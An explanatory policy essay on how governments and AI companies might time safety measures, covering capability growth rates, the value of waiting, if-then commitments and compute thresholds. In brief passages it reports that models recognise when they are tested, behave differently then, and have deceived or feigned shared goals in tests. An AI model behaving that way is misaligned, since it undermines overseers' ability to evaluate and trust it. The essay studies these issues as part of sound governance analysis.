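AI models that speed up safety research also speed up capability research, where progress is often easier to measure. If they accelerated both equally, safety would not catch up, and there would be less calendar time to notice mistakes. Automation would help safety most if companies assigned a larger share of their automated researchers to it than of their human researchers. They could do this quickly, since they can reassign computing power without hiring or retraining anyone. They would still need people, or AI systems they had good reason to trust, to check the results.

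## Is a slow response a mistake or a reasonable wait?

An institution that judges AI progress perfectly can still fall far behind it, because laws and budgets take time to pass. But an institution that acts later also knows more. Whether a slow response is a mistake depends on how much harm happens during the delay and how much the institution learns in that time.

### How far capability grows during a procedure

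Suppose a safety rule takes effect 24 months after its first draft. If capability doubles every seven months, as METR originally estimated for the time horizon, it will be about 11 times as high when the rule takes effect as it was at the first draft. If it doubles every four months, it will be 64 times as high. The multiple is 2 raised to the power of the delay divided by the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Growth during a 24-month procedure | Extra factor if officials notice six months late |
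|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 | 11 | 1.8 |
| 4 months | 8 | 64 | 2.8 |
| 3 months | 16 | 256 | 4 |

If capability doubles every four months, it doubles seven and a half times before the officials who noticed the change late have a rule in force. Six of those doublings would have happened even if these officials had noticed the change immediately.

These multiples depend heavily on the exact growth rate. For models since 2024, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 109 days on the old set of tasks and 89 days on the new one. Over 24 months, the first implies about 100-fold growth and the second about 300-fold. Growth may also slow. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a slowdown starting in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of AI companies' computing budgets.

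A model with 64 times the time horizon isn't 64 times as dangerous. METR (2026) warns that doubling the horizon less than doubles the amount of work AI can automate. An agent that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes longer to fix. Time horizons also vary between kinds of work. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen than for software and research.

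Risk may hardly change for several doublings of capability and then rise sharply. Suppose AI agents can carry out some serious kind of attack once their time horizon reaches 40 hours, and a government starts work on a safeguard that takes 24 months when the horizon is 2 hours. The horizon has to double 4.3 times before the danger arrives. If it doubles every seven months, that takes 30 months, so the safeguard is ready six months early. Even officials who started six months late would finish about a week before the danger arrived. If the horizon doubles every four months, the danger arrives after 17 months, and officials who started on time would still finish almost seven months late.

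In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox therefore advises policymakers to pay more attention to the slope of the trend than to the latest measurement. If the horizon doubles every four months, the difference between measuring it at 12 hours and at 16 moves the deadline by less than two months, whereas the difference between the two growth rates in the example moved it by 13 months.

### The value of waiting

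Suppose a government sees a 20% chance that a new kind of AI system will cause 100 units of harm over the next few years. A safeguard would prevent the harm and costs 10 units. If the government never acts, it will lose 20 units on average, so the safeguard is worth buying. But it could wait a year before deciding.

Waiting has a cost if the danger is real, because some harm, d, happens during the year and a later safeguard can't undo it. The benefit depends on r, the chance that the year brings a clear answer about whether the danger is real. If no answer comes, the government buys the safeguard anyway. Waiting therefore saves money only if there is no danger (an 80% chance) and the government finds this out. It is the better choice if

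0.8 × 10 × r > 0.2 × d

which means that d must be less than 40r. The table shows the expected total cost of waiting, compared with a cost of 10 for acting at once.

| Harm during the year, if the danger is real | Government is certain to learn the answer | One-in-four chance of learning it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 20 | 6 | 12 |
| 45 | 11 | 17 |

Waiting is sensible if most of the harm comes later or people can repair it, even if the government may learn nothing by waiting. But the government should act now if nearly half the harm comes in the first year and nobody can undo it, even if it will certainly know the truth in twelve months.

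The cost of a false alarm matters just as much. If the safeguard cost only 2, waiting would make sense only if d was below 8r. Governments should therefore rarely postpone cheap measures such as independent tests. An expensive safeguard can also be worth introducing early if the government can cancel it. Suppose the government pays 2 of the 10 in the first year and the other 8 only if the danger turns out to be real. If it is certain to find out whether the danger is real, acting now costs 3.6 on average, less than the 6 for waiting in the table's middle row.

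The example assumes that the safeguard works as soon as the government chooses it. If a law takes two years to take effect, a government that first spends a year gathering evidence goes without protection for three years. Slow institutions therefore have less time to wait than fast ones, unless they draft the law while they gather the evidence.

### Does time bring better evidence?

The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Bengio, Clare and colleagues don't recommend either course.

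It does give reasons to doubt that governments will learn much just by waiting. AI companies keep much of the information about their models private. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and tests often fail to predict how a model behaves in ordinary use. In the example, r could be low for a government that only waits, but higher for one that funds research and requires companies to report incidents.

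In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that delay also makes control harder. When a technology is new, people can still change it easily but don't know which changes it needs. By the time they have seen its effects, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. To deal with this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, he advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct later.

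Higher costs later don't always justify acting now. If the safeguard's price doubled from 10 to 20 during the year, the expected cost of waiting in the middle row would rise from 6 to 8 for a government certain to learn the answer, which is still less than the 10 it would pay to act now. The argument for acting now is much stronger when control would become impossible rather than more expensive. For example, once a company has published a model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies.

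### The case against early restrictions

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. New methods can arrive suddenly, but it takes longer to build products from them and then change how organisations work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes could cause serious harm. A tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

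If harm comes mainly from using AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, slow adoption gives governments time to learn. They oppose policies that restrict who can build or obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or bans on downloadable models, because they think these are hard to enforce, concentrate power and leave society unprepared if a single barrier fails. They prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit harm wherever it comes from, with measures such as early warning systems, incident reports and better defences against cyberattacks.

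They would also object to the 20% in the example. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but there is no similar record for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. A government can partly avoid this problem by asking how high the probability must be to justify acting now. With the middle row's figures, and if learning is certain, it must be above one in three. This helps if all credible estimates fall on the same side of that threshold, but not if they range from 1% to 50%.

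Narayanan and Kapoor compare the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend, to an asteroid that had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further observations settled whether it would hit, and they think research could similarly show whether the AI risk is real. That would be a strong reason to wait and study it. But a model may behave differently during a test, which could make the research less conclusive than tracking an asteroid.

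Slow adoption also doesn't mean that misuse will be slow. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. They still oppose strong restrictions because these would cause only a short delay, as downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. They also point out that the American government once limited exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it. The government later dropped the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

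Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release might give defenders a few months, which could still be valuable if defenders used them to repair weak systems. They also admit that governments have done little to build resilience, which requires many agencies to cooperate and legislators to provide money. Hospitals and power companies need years to improve their defences, so resilience isn't a reason for governments to wait.

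The attack on Hugging Face challenges this view more directly, because it came from models that OpenAI was still testing. Models can cause harm during development, before slow adoption could limit it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects more broadly that effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual.

### Preparing before there is proof

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) takes a position between early restriction and waiting. It advises governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to quickly build the ability to regulate, including by hiring experts, arranging secure ways to test models, and giving agencies flexible legal powers. All of this takes years, so a government that starts once the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late.

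One argument against detailed early rules is that governments predict technology badly and find it hard to revise the rules later. In 1992, Congress regulated digital home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of the law obsolete. The European Union's AI Act also supports this argument, because its first draft barely covered general-purpose AI.

The numerical example supports their main conclusion, because preparation is cheap compared with the possible harm and useful in many futures. But they go too far in saying that governments should spend almost without limit on it. Experts who can test advanced AI are scarce, and more money won't quickly produce more of them. Preparation also doesn't settle when to use the new powers, so a well-staffed agency could still find a reason to wait after every small increase in capability.

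### Deciding in advance

Trigger commitments are meant to prevent this. A company promises to have safeguards in place once a model reaches a given capability, which Holden Karnofsky calls a "tripwire" in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If the safeguards aren't ready, the company has to delay the model. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic.

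Karnofsky's main example is a model whose advice could give people without expertise a substantial chance of making a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Its developer would have to reliably prevent users from getting such advice and make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model.

People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can agree on this plan. Those who expect the capability soon would get safeguards soon, while those who think it will never come would expect to pay for little more than tests. The commitment also shortens the decision lag, because people debate the response before they need it.

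Choosing a test is harder. The most direct experiment would ask novices to make a real weapon with the model's help, but that is too dangerous. Karnofsky suggests several substitutes. Researchers could give novices similar laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, though this is slow and expensive. They could also let novices consult a human expert, record their questions, and later see whether a model answers them as well as the expert did. The cheapest option is a quiz on biology or chemistry. Because a quiz is easier than making a weapon, a model that fails it is probably safe in this respect. Anthropic's models now mostly pass, but a model that passes may still be safe.

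Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that safeguards become mandatory while a model is still some way below the tripwire. The buffer must at least cover the time needed to prepare the safeguards. If they take 12 months, work on them has to start when capability is at most 1/3.3 of the dangerous level with a seven-month doubling time, and at most 1/8 with a four-month one. METR's time horizons have typically been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, and allowing for an error of that size would double the buffers to factors of about 7 and 16. Larger buffers cause more false alarms, so people who disagree about acting early will also disagree about how large the buffer should be.

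Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* for adopting imperfect measures early and improving them with practice. This is sensible when tests are new, but when AI companies revise their own thresholds, outsiders often can't tell whether the companies are correcting a bad test or avoiding an expensive duty. It would help if companies needed someone else's approval to change a threshold.

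*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that companies act on the promises they would have made a few years ago. It argues that a reasonable person in 2020 might have promised to pause if AI appeared to deceive people or only pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have now done such things, at least in tests, so, on this argument, companies should pause. The argument's weakness is that people in 2020 knew little about how such behaviour would appear or how much harm it would do. Still, NASA's engineers also had reasons to relax their standard after each damaged O-ring. If a company had made a written promise, it would at least have to explain what it had learned that justified breaking that promise.

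### Computing thresholds in AI law

The best-known legal triggers are based on how much computing is used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as a multiplication. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Its provider must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, more than any model had used by then, according to Lawfare.

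Training compute is a practical trigger because a company can estimate it before training begins, and it doesn't depend on how well anyone writes a test. The European rule is also binding. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

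The amount of computing used to train a model, however, is a rough measure of its danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that better data and more efficient methods can make a model more capable without extra computing, and suggests using the threshold mainly to choose which models to examine. Bengio and colleagues add that developers can now improve results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count. The threshold can therefore miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones. The AI Act partly allows for the second error by letting a company contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

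A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that the computing used to train the largest models grew four- to fivefold a year over the previous decade. At that rate, developers would reach a threshold set ten times above today's largest model in about a year and a half. The largest model of 2023 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so developers would reach Biden's threshold in about six months.

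Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would cross each threshold by projecting the world's total AI computing, then dividing the part used for training among models of different sizes. They based this division on the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

| Threshold | Public models in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
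| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

These figures aren't an exact count of the models the law would cover, since some will never reach the European market. But a regulator that based its staffing on the number of models in 2025 could soon have far too few people.

One solution is a threshold that moves with the technology, covering every model that used at least a tenth as much computing as the largest so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that this would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That workload would be manageable, but the law would then contain a shifting baseline. A model that could help someone make a weapon would no longer be covered once others had used more than ten times as much computing, even though it was just as dangerous as before. A moving threshold makes sense only if society's defences improve at about the same pace as AI, or if a separate test still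 covers the older models.

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold as technology develops. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶, but notes that the law contains no formula for doing so. No independent technical system checks the figures companies report. A company might also stay below the threshold by training a small model on a larger one's answers, or by dividing the training into parts.

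Experts disagree about where a stricter threshold should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, of which only four give a number. Those four would ban training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At recent growth rates, that thousandfold difference equals four to five years of growth in computing. Negotiators would have to settle nearly all of the argument about how early to act before a treaty's threshold could trigger action automatically.

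### Automatic rules in other fields

Stock exchanges have long used automatic triggers. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the circuit breakers that followed the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. In March 2020, falls of 7% in the S&P 500 halted American trading four times, for 15 minutes each, without anyone having to decide during the panic whether the fall was serious enough.

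In January 2016, China introduced a similar rule with a lower trigger. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four trading days, and regulators then suspended it. Many observers thought it had made the falls worse, because investors hurried to sell before trading stopped. AI companies might similarly hurry to release a model before a new threshold takes effect.

Automatic rules for public spending have a mixed record over longer periods. In the 1970s, after decades of irregular decisions by Congress, the United States began raising Social Security pensions automatically with prices. The first formula gave new pensioners too much, so Congress corrected it in 1977, but the automatic increases continue today. A 1997 formula for doctors' pay under Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, automatically cut fees when spending grew too fast. After one cut in 2002,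 Congress passed 17 laws to prevent further ones, and in 2015 it abolished the formula.

The difference is probably that pensioners wanted their rule applied, while doctors lobbied against theirs. A trigger that stops a company from releasing a model is more like the Medicare formula, because the cost falls on a few well-organised companies and the benefit is spread across the public. A trigger that only requires an outside test would cost those companies less, so it would be more likely to survive its first use.
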